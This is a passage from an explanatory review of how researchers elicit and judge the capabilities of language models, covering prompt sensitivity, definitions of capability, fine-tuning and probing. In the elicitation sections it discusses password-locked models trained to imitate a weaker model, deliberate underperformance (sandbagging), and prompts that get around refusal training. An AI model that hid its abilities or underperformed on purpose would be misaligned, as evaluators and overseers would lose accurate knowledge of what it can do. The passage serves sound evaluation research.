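Larger groups of words follow the same pattern, and all the effects add up to the model's score for the full question. One example asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model's answer wrong. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

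When a template change altered the answer, about half of the important effects reversed direction, and fewer than 7% kept both their direction and roughly their size. Most effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues turned these changes into a sensitivity score with a maximum of 2 and applied it to 50 open models. The most stable, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. Instruction tuning, worked examples, and larger size within a model series all lowered sensitivity. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than models that use all of them. The improvements came mainly from small groups of words, whose effects became more stable, while the effects of large groups remained unstable.

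Part of this last result may come from the arithmetic. The effect of a group of k words is calculated by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ scores, or 1,024 scores for ten words. If a new template changed each score independently by a similar random amount, the ten-word group's effect would typically change 32 times as much as a single score. The decomposition also fits any function exactly, so a good fit doesn't show that the model works by combining these groups of words.

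*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows how easily an explanation based on a model's internals can go wrong. It tested GPT-2 small, a base model with 124 million parameters, on 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The sentences varied the object being given. With seven of the eight objects, the model was right 92.5% of the time on average. With "the keys", it was right 6.7% of the time, about 86 points lower. Across five random samples of sentences, its accuracy with "the keys" ranged from 7% to 25%.

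Moghadasi and Ghaderi then split the activations into thousands of features. One feature, which an automatic labelling tool had linked to cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones. The feature tracked the word "keys", but removing it lowered accuracy on these sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%. The experiment therefore did not show that the feature caused the errors, or that the model had confused two meanings of "keys". In the other four samples, a different feature had the strongest link to failure.

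Another possible explanation is the scorer, which counted a response as a failure unless its first word was the correct name. "Gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If GPT-2 wrote "the", it was following a common phrase and had not necessarily mixed up the two people. Comparing only the probabilities of "John" and "Mary" would test this.

### Training a model to ignore the wording

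Training a model on many phrasings of the same question might teach it to treat them alike. Sadrieh tested this on four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Simply mixing the phrasings gave the highest accuracy on three of the four, but did not reliably reduce the variation within single items. One possible reason is that different phrasings adjust the model's weights in different directions. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings produced opposite adjustments to 57% of the trained weights, and averaging these adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size.

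Sadrieh therefore developed Prompt-TIES, which discards the smallest adjustments, then averages only the remaining ones that move each weight in the majority direction. In the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, this roughly halved the variance within items. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 29%, so considerable sensitivity remained.

The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and suspects LoRA was the reason. The experiment can't confirm this because model size and training method changed together. The larger models also had less variance to remove, with lowest values below 0.03, compared with 0.06 in the small models.

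Even where Prompt-TIES worked, it barely improved the scores of the worst templates. It reduced disagreements on single items but did not fix templates that did badly on nearly every item, as some did on HellaSwag. Two other methods directly penalised differences between phrasings, one in the output probabilities and the other in the activations. Their gains on the training tasks did not carry over to the test tasks.

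More consistent answers can also be wrong. Sadrieh examined six items from COPA, a test of cause and effect, on which Llama3.2-1B had been especially unstable after training on mixed phrasings. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of the six items, but one of those four answers was wrong.

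## What it means to say that a model has a capability

A model that fails under every template may lack the ability being tested, or the templates may share a flaw that hides it. Defining a capability as "what a model can do under suitable conditions" doesn't settle such cases, because people disagree about which conditions are suitable. Anwar and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition, and warn that results can seem contradictory when researchers merely mean different things by "capability". Most researchers use the word to mean a score, success when the model tries, or something inside the model that its answers may not show.

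### Capability as a score

In practice, researchers usually credit a model with a capability when it does well on tasks that seem to require it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts this into a formula. A capability is present in model M if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here m measures success on question q under prompt p, E is the average over a stated range of questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline. The average must be significantly above the baseline and remain so when the wording changes slightly. A single failure proves little because it may come from random variation in the output, an ambiguous question or an error in extracting the answer (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026).

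This definition lets anyone with access to the model check the claim, but choosing the prompts is difficult. Suppose a model scores 90% under one prompt and 25%, the chance level, under nine others. Its average across all ten is 31.5%, but with only the best prompt it would be 90%. People who disagree about whether the model has the ability will therefore argue over which prompts to include in the average.

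The range of questions matters too. Anwar and colleagues suggest stating it in the form "model f has capability g over domain A". For example, a model might have the capability of addition over whole numbers below 1,000. Stating the domain stops readers from taking success on small numbers as success on all numbers. But a test covers only some of the inputs in the domain, so the evaluator still needs a reason to expect success on the rest.

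A model can also score well on a test for reasons other than having the ability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give two examples. GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset that researchers used to test causal reasoning. BERT, an older language model, did well at judging whether a conclusion followed from given premises, but largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed. Harding and Sharadin add that most abilities, such as organising a particular person's calendar, have no benchmark, so having an ability can't simply mean scoring well on one.

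### Capability as success when trying

Many researchers would judge a model's capability by whichever prompt works best. On this view, which Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt template, the tokenizer and the sampling method. A model can therefore score low under one prompt and still have the ability. But this definition is too generous, because it counts a model as capable even if it only copies an answer printed in the template.

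Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional analysis, on which a model can do a task if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model tries to add, in their sense, if aiming at the sum explains its output better than copying, guessing or any other activity does. This does not imply that the model wants anything.

To test whether a model is trying to do a task, an evaluator changes the input. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt also contains the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer will stay at 57 when the numbers change, because the model gave the right answer to 23 + 34 without trying to add. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and scores the others.

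The distinction between trying a task and succeeding at it helps explain why different prompts raise scores. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples make a model more likely to try the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries to fulfil them. Prompts that get around the refusals show that the ability is still there.

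Anwar and colleagues make a similar distinction between a capability failure, where the model can't do the task, and an intent-alignment failure, where it doesn't identify or act on what the person wants. The base model that continued in French instead of translating is an example of intent-alignment failure.

However, the test for trying can inflate the scores of prompt-sensitive models. Suppose a model is always right on 60 of 100 questions, always wrong on 10, and right under half of the wordings on the other 30. Its average score is 75%. The answers to those 30 questions fail the test because they change when only the wording does. The evaluator discards them and scores the model on the remaining 70 questions, where it gets 60 right, or 86%. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way to detect trying, and say that researchers may also need to look inside the model. They also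 advise caution when few outputs remain after others are discarded.

A model that never tries poses another problem. If developers trained a model until no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that most people would say the training had removed the ability, and they outline an amendment for such cases.

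### Capability as internal competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the correct form, while one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines. In one of Firestone's examples, babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. A test that requires hand control adds a task demand, which is a difficulty that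 isn't part of the ability being tested. Task demands can be especially misleading when evaluators test small models.

A language model's competence might be a computation in its network. Anwar and colleagues describe the view that a model can add if some part of its network can perform addition, even if that part is never active.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this kind of hidden ability in small image generators. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. For part of the training, the ordinary prompt failed, but the researchers could get the right picture by altering the model's internal representations. They count this as a capability because their definition does not depend on how a researcher gets the output.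 The images were only 32 pixels wide, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to generative models in general.

Under this definition, an intervention may supply the capability it is supposed to reveal. For example, a researcher who can change the activations freely could write the answer into them. Information in the activations is also not enough to show that a model has a capability. Ferrara's classifier could identify interventions from the activations of models whose own reports were no more accurate than chance, but this did not show that the models could use that information in their reports.

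Anwar and colleagues also describe a statistical approach borrowed from psychological testing. Researchers compare many models' scores on many questions, look for hidden factors that explain why some scores rise and fall together, and treat each factor as a capability. But these factors describe differences between models, so they do not show whether a particular prompt hid a model's ability. They may also have no natural interpretation as abilities.

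### Arguing from success

Whichever definition evaluators prefer, they have to infer the capability from results. When a model succeeds, the argument is:

1. The model succeeds more often than chance under prompt p.
2. p does not contain what is needed to answer.
3. Prompts matched to p in other respects do not lead to success.
4. Therefore, the model supplied the ability.

A score above chance under prompt p may be luck if p was the best of many prompts. If a model guesses on 100 questions with two options each, and its scores under 20 prompts are independent, the best score will average about 59%. Testing the best prompt on new questions would reveal this, because its expected score there is still 50%.

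It is harder to judge whether p contains what is needed. A text that is the same for every question can't reveal the individual answers. For instance, the document in the Qwen experiments could not indicate which runs contained an injection. But a fixed text can contain a method. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add and is given a prompt explaining in full detail how to multiply by repeated addition. If the model then multiplies correctly, the prompt may have revealed an ability or created one. They say researchers still need a theory that distinguishes the two.

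Matched prompts can rule out explanations such as the length or tone of p, but they do not show whether the ability came from the model or from p. If meaningless filler worked as well as p, that would strengthen the case that the model supplied the ability, since filler contains no method. A more direct control is to give p to a second model known to lack the ability. If that model also succeeds, p probably supplies much of what is needed.

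Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not establish which ability the model used. It may have memorized the answers, as GPT-4 did, or used a shortcut, as BERT did. Evaluators therefore also need new questions that a model could not answer from memory or with likely shortcuts.

### Arguing from failure

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show an ability it has, by prompts, examples, tools or brief training. Failed elicitation is a low score from a model that has the ability. To conclude that an ability is missing, an evaluator has to argue that elicitation has not failed:

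1. The model failed under every prompt tried.
2. If it had the ability, at least one of these prompts would probably have revealed it.
3. Therefore, it probably lacks the ability.

The failures are usually easy to establish, so the conclusion depends mostly on the premise about what the prompts would have revealed. Let r be the probability that the prompts reveal the ability if the model has it. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks it 50% likely that the model has the ability, and a model without it always fails. After the failures, the probability that the model has it is

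(1 − r)/(2 − r)

This is about 5% if r is 95%, but 41% if r is 30%. In the second case, the failures should barely change the evaluator's belief.

Adding prompts increases the chance that at least one will reveal an ability only if the prompts are different enough. If each of 20 prompts has an independent 10% chance of revealing the ability, the overall chance is 88%. If the prompts are paraphrases that all succeed or fail together, it remains 10%. Someone who reports that a model failed under 20 prompts should therefore say how the prompts differed. It is also useful to know whether the same prompts reveal the ability in a model that certainly has it, such as one in which researchers have deliberately planted it.

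*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives a simple case in which r was low. Three commercial models wrote 300 stories and pieces of advice, and none solved a problem by supernatural means or unexplained coincidence. When Shigemura asked directly for examples, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. Shigemura alone classified all the stories and advice, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the original prompts had not asked for supernatural solutions, so their absence was not good evidence that the models couldn't produce them.

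Firestone describes cases where the argument is much stronger. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but no grammar, even though signing removed the main obstacle.

Firestone makes a similar case about image-recognition networks asked to judge whether two shapes were the same. Nine networks performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. The test had only two possible answers, the images were simple, and image resolution did not explain the difference. Firestone concludes that these networks really differed from people, but accepts that some other test might still reveal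 the ability. The conclusion applies only to the kind of network tested.

Anwar and colleagues say that prompting and fine-tuning cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks an ability. This is true if "rigorously establish" means prove, since nobody can try every prompt. But if a model fails on a varied and well-chosen set of prompts, that can still make it unlikely that the model has the ability.

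### From encouragement to retraining

The definitions disagree most clearly about how much help a model may receive. Suppose a model almost always fails to multiply three-digit numbers when the prompt contains only the question, but gets 90% of new problems right with one of the forms of help below. The table shows whether this success would prove that the original model could already multiply. The score column allows any prompt but no training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* draws a similar line between latent abilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which require training.

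| Help | Score | Success when trying | Internal competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that the task is possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant filler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three worked examples | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A full algorithm | Yes | Yes | No |
| The answer itself | Yes | No | No |
| Ten training examples | No | Probably | Probably |
| Ten thousand training examples | No | No | No |

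Under the score definition, a model that copies the answer from its prompt counts as able to multiply. Prompts that contain the answer can be banned, but deciding what else to ban requires some idea of the ability that does not come from the score. The definition also does not distinguish a model that needed ten training examples from one that needed ten thousand. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Each product is below one million, so one answer contains at most 20 bits of information and ten contain at most 200, far too few to store all the products. If ten examples are enough for 90% accuracy on new problems, the model probably had most of what it needed beforehand. Ten thousand examples still cover only 1.2% of the pairs, but training on them could have taught the model a new procedure.

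The conditional analysis excludes copying. If the evaluator changes the numbers in the question but leaves the supplied answer as it was, a model that copies will give the old answer. A model that follows the algorithm passes the test, because its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. However, the analysis also credits a model that follows instructions well with every task that someone can explain in a prompt. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original. The amount of computation needed could, they suggest, measure how hard the ability is to elicit, but there is no obvious cut-off.

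The internal definition depends on what the model contained before it received help, and the same help can reveal one ability and teach another. Three worked examples are unlikely to teach a model multiplication, but they are enough to convey the whole rule if the task is to add 7 to a number. Researchers would have to examine the network to be sure whether the help revealed or taught an ability, and even then they may disagree about what counts as already having it. For example, many image-recognition networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Other researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture was no longer a useful clue, and these networks relied on shape. Firestone concludes that such networks were always able to use shape but had no need to. By the distinction in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the ability was absent, because the networks needed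 training to acquire it.

A prompt can also help with only part of a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes measuring performance in three conditions: without help, with correct results for the earlier steps supplied in the prompt, and with false ones supplied. For 347 × 126, the earlier steps are the partial products 347 × 100 = 34,700, 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 6 = 2,082. Suppose a model gets 10% of such problems right alone, 95% with the correct partial products and 2% with false ones. It can evidently add the partial products, so its difficulty lies in producing them. It also relies on the ones in the prompt even when they are wrong.

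A yes-or-no verdict on whether a model can multiply hides how much its accuracy depends on help. A description such as "gets 10% right alone and 95% when given the partial products" is more useful, and people who define capability differently can all accept it. When a single verdict is necessary, the help should not include the part of the task being tested. For example, the prompt can give the full multiplication algorithm in a test of following instructions, but not in a test of knowing how to multiply.

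### Possible and dependable performance

One could object that none of this matters in practice. People use ordinary prompts, and an ability that appears only after a carefully written document is of no use to them. For someone choosing a model for a product, this is largely right. If s(p) is the success rate under prompt p, and w(p) is the share of users who write that prompt, then this person needs the average

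Σ w(p) s(p)

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack needs the highest value of s(p) that a determined person could reach. Suppose 95% of users write prompts with a success rate of 5%, and the other 5% write prompts with a success rate of 90%. The average is about 9%, which is too low for a product, but an attacker who finds one of the better prompts succeeds 90% of the time.

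A model that solves a task in 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. That is enough for someone who can recognise a correct solution, for example by running a program, but it does not help a user who asks once and has to trust the answer.

Calling a task possible for a model still requires a minimum probability of success. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a given ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average, but nobody would say that it can do the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore treats a task as practically impossible for a model if the probability of success is below a tiny threshold ε, and as reliably solvable if it is above a higher threshold δ. The lower threshold should depend on how many attempts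 someone can make, and the higher one on how serious an error would be.

Many abilities fall between the thresholds or depend on the input. Anwar and colleagues cite a counting task on which GPT-4 was much less accurate when the right answer was an uncommon number, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. They suggest that researchers distinguish between claims that an ability is completely absent, partially present and robustly present. One success that can't be explained by luck or copying refutes the claim of complete absence, but showing that an ability is robust requires success across many inputs and prompts.

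The conditions of use can also hide an ability or make one unnecessary. If a filter blocks every harmful output, the product can't produce harmful text, although the model inside it still can. A model that has memorised the answers to a fixed list of questions is dependable in a product where users can ask only those questions, even if it can't answer any others.

Models can also rank differently on the two quantities. Suppose model A scores 60% under each of ten prompts, while model B scores 90% under one of them and 30% under the other nine. If users write all ten equally often, A averages 60% and B averages 36%, so A is the better choice for them. But B can reach 90%, and an evaluator who tested B with only one of the nine weaker prompts would miss this.

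## How to tell failed elicitation from a missing capability

An evaluator can look for the cause of a low score in stages, from checks that take minutes to ones that need access to the model's weights. Suppose a model scores 6% on 200 questions such as "On which day of the week did 14 March 1951 fall?" Random guessing would score about 14%, so a lack of ability can't be the whole explanation.

### Reading the outputs

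The easiest check is to read the answers that the scorer marked wrong. In this example, the model often wrote "Wed." while the scorer accepted only "Wednesday". When the evaluator corrects the scorer and re-marks the same outputs, the score rises to 15%, so the scorer had caused the unusually low result. But random guessing would score about the same, so the answers are still no evidence that the model has the ability. The evaluator should also read some answers marked right, because correcting only the failures can raise the score but never lower it.

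In its guidelines for testing how well models work autonomously, METR (2024) recommends different treatments for three kinds of failure.

| Kind | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it during development, then let it count |
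| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Choose one of the two treatments during development |

Under METR's guidelines, a model's habit is probably a spurious cause of failure if it keeps causing errors in the same direction and an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it. For instance, a model might always assume that tasks are easier than they are. METR based these categories on experience and had not tested them experimentally. The guidelines also allow evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success, which assumes that the model would have got everything else right. Evaluators can avoid this assumption by fixing the problem and rerunning the task.

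Refusals can make a low score especially uninformative. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, asked the open model DeepSeek-7B whether it detected an injected thought. The model said yes in only 3 of 240 trials with an injection (1.2%). It typically replied that, as an AI language model, it could not detect or interpret thoughts. METR classes incorrect claims of inability as spurious failures, so the low score mostly reflects the model's default answer to such questions. But the model also claimed a detection in 4 of 60 trials without an injection, so its answers aren't evidence of a hidden ability either.

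If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can look for knowledge that rarely appears in the written answer. In the calendar test, they can compare the probability the model gives "Wednesday" on dates that fell on a Wednesday with the probability it gives "Wednesday" on other dates. An average of 20% on the first group and 13% on the second would show that the model has some information about the answer. Comparing the same word in both groups removes the effect of any general preference for it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find small shifts towards "yes" in a model that almost always answered "no".

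If the two averages are equal, the model apparently can't answer immediately, but it might still be able to work out the answer in writing. Similarly, most people can't immediately name the weekday of a date in 1951.

### Changing the prompt

The next step is to reword the question, then add worked examples and let the model reason before it answers. Suppose the score stays at 15% after rewording and examples but rises to 70% when the evaluator asks the model to write out its steps. In that case, the model can calculate weekdays, but the earlier prompts did not elicit that ability. If the score stayed at 15% throughout, the evaluator would know only that these kinds of prompt do not work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also includes tools and repeated attempts among the methods to try. Its guidance, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*,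 tells researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that could help.

When a prompt raises the score, the evaluator needs controls to find out why. For example, if the prompt included a page explaining how to calculate weekdays, the evaluator can replace that page with meaningless text of the same length, like the lorem ipsum in the Qwen experiments. This shows whether the extra length was enough to raise the score.

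An evaluator can also test the model with a false explanation, changing one rule in the prompt to say, for example, that leap years come every five years. If the model makes exactly the errors this rule would produce, it is following the explanation, and at least part of the method came from the prompt. If it still answers correctly, it probably already knew the method and needed only encouragement or a clearer task. In the Qwen experiments, a false account of fine-tuning worked better than the true account of injection, which is evidence that the model did not need an accurate explanation.

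The evaluator should also include questions with known answers. If the model can't answer "Which day follows Tuesday?" in the same format, the format is probably at fault. In yes/no tests, questions whose answer is certainly "no" reveal any general shift towards "yes". In Llama-3.1-8B, such a shift explained the whole apparent effect.

The last control is to give the same prompt to a model that cannot have the ability, such as a very small one that fails at simple arithmetic. If its score also rises to 70%, the prompt probably supplies the method or the answers. A low score is weaker evidence that the prompt doesn't supply them, because a very small model may be unable to follow long instructions.

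### The best of 20 prompts

Luck alone can make the best of many prompts look good. On 100 questions with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, and the highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 equally good prompts with independent errors therefore scores on average about

50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59%

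With 20 prompts and 100 questions, the evaluator would report a nine-point gain from a prompt that is no better than the rest. Testing 100 prompts would raise the expected best score to about 63%. Testing 20 prompts on 1,000 questions would lower it to about 53%.

Errors are rarely independent, because evaluators usually test all the prompts on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy for the model, every score rises. When the correlation between any two prompts' scores is ρ, the expected best score becomes

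50 + 1.87 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, this is about 55%. Sharing questions therefore reduces the inflation from choosing the best prompt, but not the error common to all the scores.

The remedy is to choose a prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. METR uses separate development and test sets, and treats a much higher score on the development set as a warning that the evaluators have fitted their methods to particular tasks. Evaluators can also commit to their choices before they see the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, which would let readers distinguish a planned prompt from one picked because it scored best.

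Development and test questions must also differ in more than wording. If both sets contain the same 100 dates in different sentences, a prompt that includes some of the answers will do well on both.

### Models with a planted ability

If no prompt works, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on solved examples and test it on separate items. To find out how often fine-tuning reveals an ability that prompts miss, researchers need models known to have a hidden ability.

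In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these locked models on good answers, without using the password, and compared the results with what the models could do with the password.

| Task | Good examples needed | Hidden performance recovered |
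|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Often one | Nearly all with more examples |
| Competition mathematics | Often one | Nearly all with more examples |
| Explaining errors in programs | Few | A large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | A few hundred | Nearly all |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more examples because a single letter contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. An evaluator who fine-tuned on 20 multiple-choice questions and saw no improvement would therefore have weak evidence that the ability was missing. The gap in explaining errors may also come from the examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had made the locked model better at this skill than fine-tuning on the available explanations could.

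One example could hardly have taught a model to program. The weak model, Pythia-1B, serves as a rough control, since it had trained on the strong model's solutions to a tenth of the problems and still programmed poorly. Because it is a smaller model, its result shows only that good examples are not enough for every model.

Fine-tuning on poor examples recovered less of the locked models' ability. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, an older open model, did better than Llama-7B but often much worse than they could with the password. This matters when a model may be better than the people or models that write its examples. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

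Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when each kind had its own password. For example, fine-tuning on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. But fine-tuning on an area that the researchers had never locked was not very effective at unlocking the rest. An evaluator without examples of the exact task can therefore fine-tune on related ones, but if performance doesn't improve, that is only weak evidence that the capability is missing.

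The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which doesn't need examples of good answers as long as someone can recognise a correct one. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining errors, but worked poorly in mathematics. There, the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solved so few problems that there was almost nothing to reward. When the researchers trained a locked model to produce random tokens instead, reinforcement learning failed entirely. So a model that never produces a correct answer by chance may look incapable even after long training.

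In another check, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although these answers showed no better way to solve the problems. Some of the unlocking may therefore come from further training itself, whatever the training data contains.

Hidden abilities may be harder to elicit in natural cases than these results suggest. The researchers usually added the lock to a finished model, and such locks may be superficial. In a simpler experiment with models of 18 million parameters, those locked throughout training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The strong models had also received extra training on the tasks, which may have made the hidden ability easier to reach. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than a model that deliberately underperforms.

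### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create one?

When fine-tuning brings out an ability in a password-locked model, researchers know that the model already had it. With other models, the fine-tuning may have created the ability.

Rivera's experiment with DeepSeek-7B shows how difficult it is to tell failed elicitation from a missing capability. Rivera injected 40 concepts, each at the last token of the prompt, and trained the model to respond "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept, or with a denial when there was no injection. Rivera then tested 20 new concepts at four injection strengths. The trained model detected 95% of these 80 injections and also named the concept in 70%. It gave no false positives in 60 trials without an injection.

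The 85% accuracy in Rivera's abstract is the best result from four injection strengths, and it came from the lowest. Accuracy fell to 75%, 65% and 55% as strength increased. The difference is probably not just luck, but the 70% average is a better summary because Rivera compared the strengths on the same 20 concepts. The 60 trials without false alarms may also be less informative than they seem, because with no injected concept they can differ only in wording or random sampling.

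One could argue that the model must already have had the ability, because Rivera trained added weights equal to only 0.45% of its parameters and it succeeded on concepts it had not seen in training. Macar and colleagues draw this conclusion from later work by Rivera and Africa, in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms. They see these results as support for their view that ordinary prompts reveal only part of models' introspective ability.

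But the amount of training is informative only relative to how much the model had to learn. Ten examples contain far too little information to teach the whole multiplication table, but 40 concepts are enough to teach a rule as short as "if the activations at this position are unusual, say that you detect a thought". Naming the concept may also be easy, because Rivera made each vector from a request to talk about that concept, so injecting it just before the answer already makes the concept's name more likely. Training may have taught the model only to put "I detect an injected thought about" before the name. Rivera accepts that the model may have learned to translate disturbances into words without recognising anything about its own state.

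Injecting random vectors of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. If the trained model also reported thoughts after random injections, it would have learned to respond to any large disturbance. Testing injections at other layers and positions would show whether it had learned more than one narrow rule.

Tests on tasks the model was not trained on provide better evidence. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. They then asked the models which of two injections was stronger, a question that had not appeared in training. The results below are for Llama-1B, averaged over injection layers and strengths.

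| Task | Chance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the altered sentence (trained) | 10% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Find the stronger injection (untrained) | 50% | 30.2% | 52.2% |

Hahami and colleagues describe the second row as a 22-point gain that generalised to a new task, but 52.2% is close to chance, and the two figures in the last column come from different variants of the training. The variant that reached 60.6% on the first task reached only 47.8% on the second. The starting score of 30.2% is also strange. A model that always answered "1" would score 50%, because the researchers swapped the strengths in each pair, so 30.2% means that Llama-1B systematically favoured the weaker injection. Reversing all its answers would have given a score of 69.8%, so on average the original model's answers contained more information about strength than the trained model's.

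The average may hide success in some settings. At its best layer and strength, Llama-1B improved from 49.9% to 100% on the untrained task, which is unlikely to be luck. This is evidence that some of the training carried over, but not that the model learned to compare injections in general.

For larger models, accuracy at the best setting is a poor measure of the effect of training, because Llama-3B and Llama-8B had already reached 100% before training. Their average accuracy at finding the altered sentence rose from 14.4% to 34.7% and from 16.8% to 28.3%, respectively. In these models, training seems to have extended an existing ability to more layers and strengths, whereas Llama-1B had reached at most 15.4% on the same task beforehand. This comparison is uncertain, though, because in a separate test by the same researchers with only five sentences, the untrained Llama-3B peaked at about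 65%, which is hard to reconcile with 100% on ten sentences.

The model's reports can also become accurate for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to report an internal signal by relying on other signals correlated with it. For example, if a model's confidence is usually low on long questions, it could learn to report low confidence whenever a question is long, without using its internal confidence. Researchers can test for this by changing the confidence signal while leaving the question unchanged, then checking whether the report changes. When Tang and colleagues trained models on cases where they had altered the internal signal in this way, the reports became more accurate, especially on data unlike the training data.

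If fine-tuning on good examples fails to bring out an ability, and the same procedure worked on a planted ability of similar difficulty, the failure is evidence that the model lacks the ability and that a small amount of training does not create it.

### Probing the activations

Researchers can also look inside the model for information that does not appear in its answers. For example, they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the correct answer, from the model's activations.

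Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model with checkpoints available from throughout training. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. They also trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

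The early model therefore had the information but did not use it to answer. Later training greatly improved the answers while the probe's accuracy hardly changed, so the early model probably lacked a way to turn the information into an answer. It had an important part of the ability to locate injections, but calling this a hidden ability would overstate what it could do.

The probe also reached 37.2% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. An injected vector leaves traces even there, because information passes from one layer and token to the next. An untrained network is a useful control because it has the same structure as the trained model but cannot have the ability. If a probe reaches 37% on a trained model, it may have found nothing that the model learned, even though 37% is well above chance.

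A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. To test that, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes as expected. If a probe fails, the information may still be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

Injection settings matter as much in this test as wording does in an ordinary one. The finished model gave the right answer in 89.6% of trials with the injection at layer 0, but in 37.7% with the same relative strength at layer 6. Rubin and colleagues warn that a weak result at one injection site does not show that the model generally lacks the ability. They chose their main setting after examining many others, but checked the choice by selecting a setting on some random seeds and testing it on the rest. The same setting gave the highest answer accuracy each time.

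### How much a failed search shows

If every stage fails, the conclusion again depends on r, the probability that the search reveals an ability the model has. If π is the initial probability that the model has it, then after a failed search

P(absent) = (1 − π)/(1 − πr)

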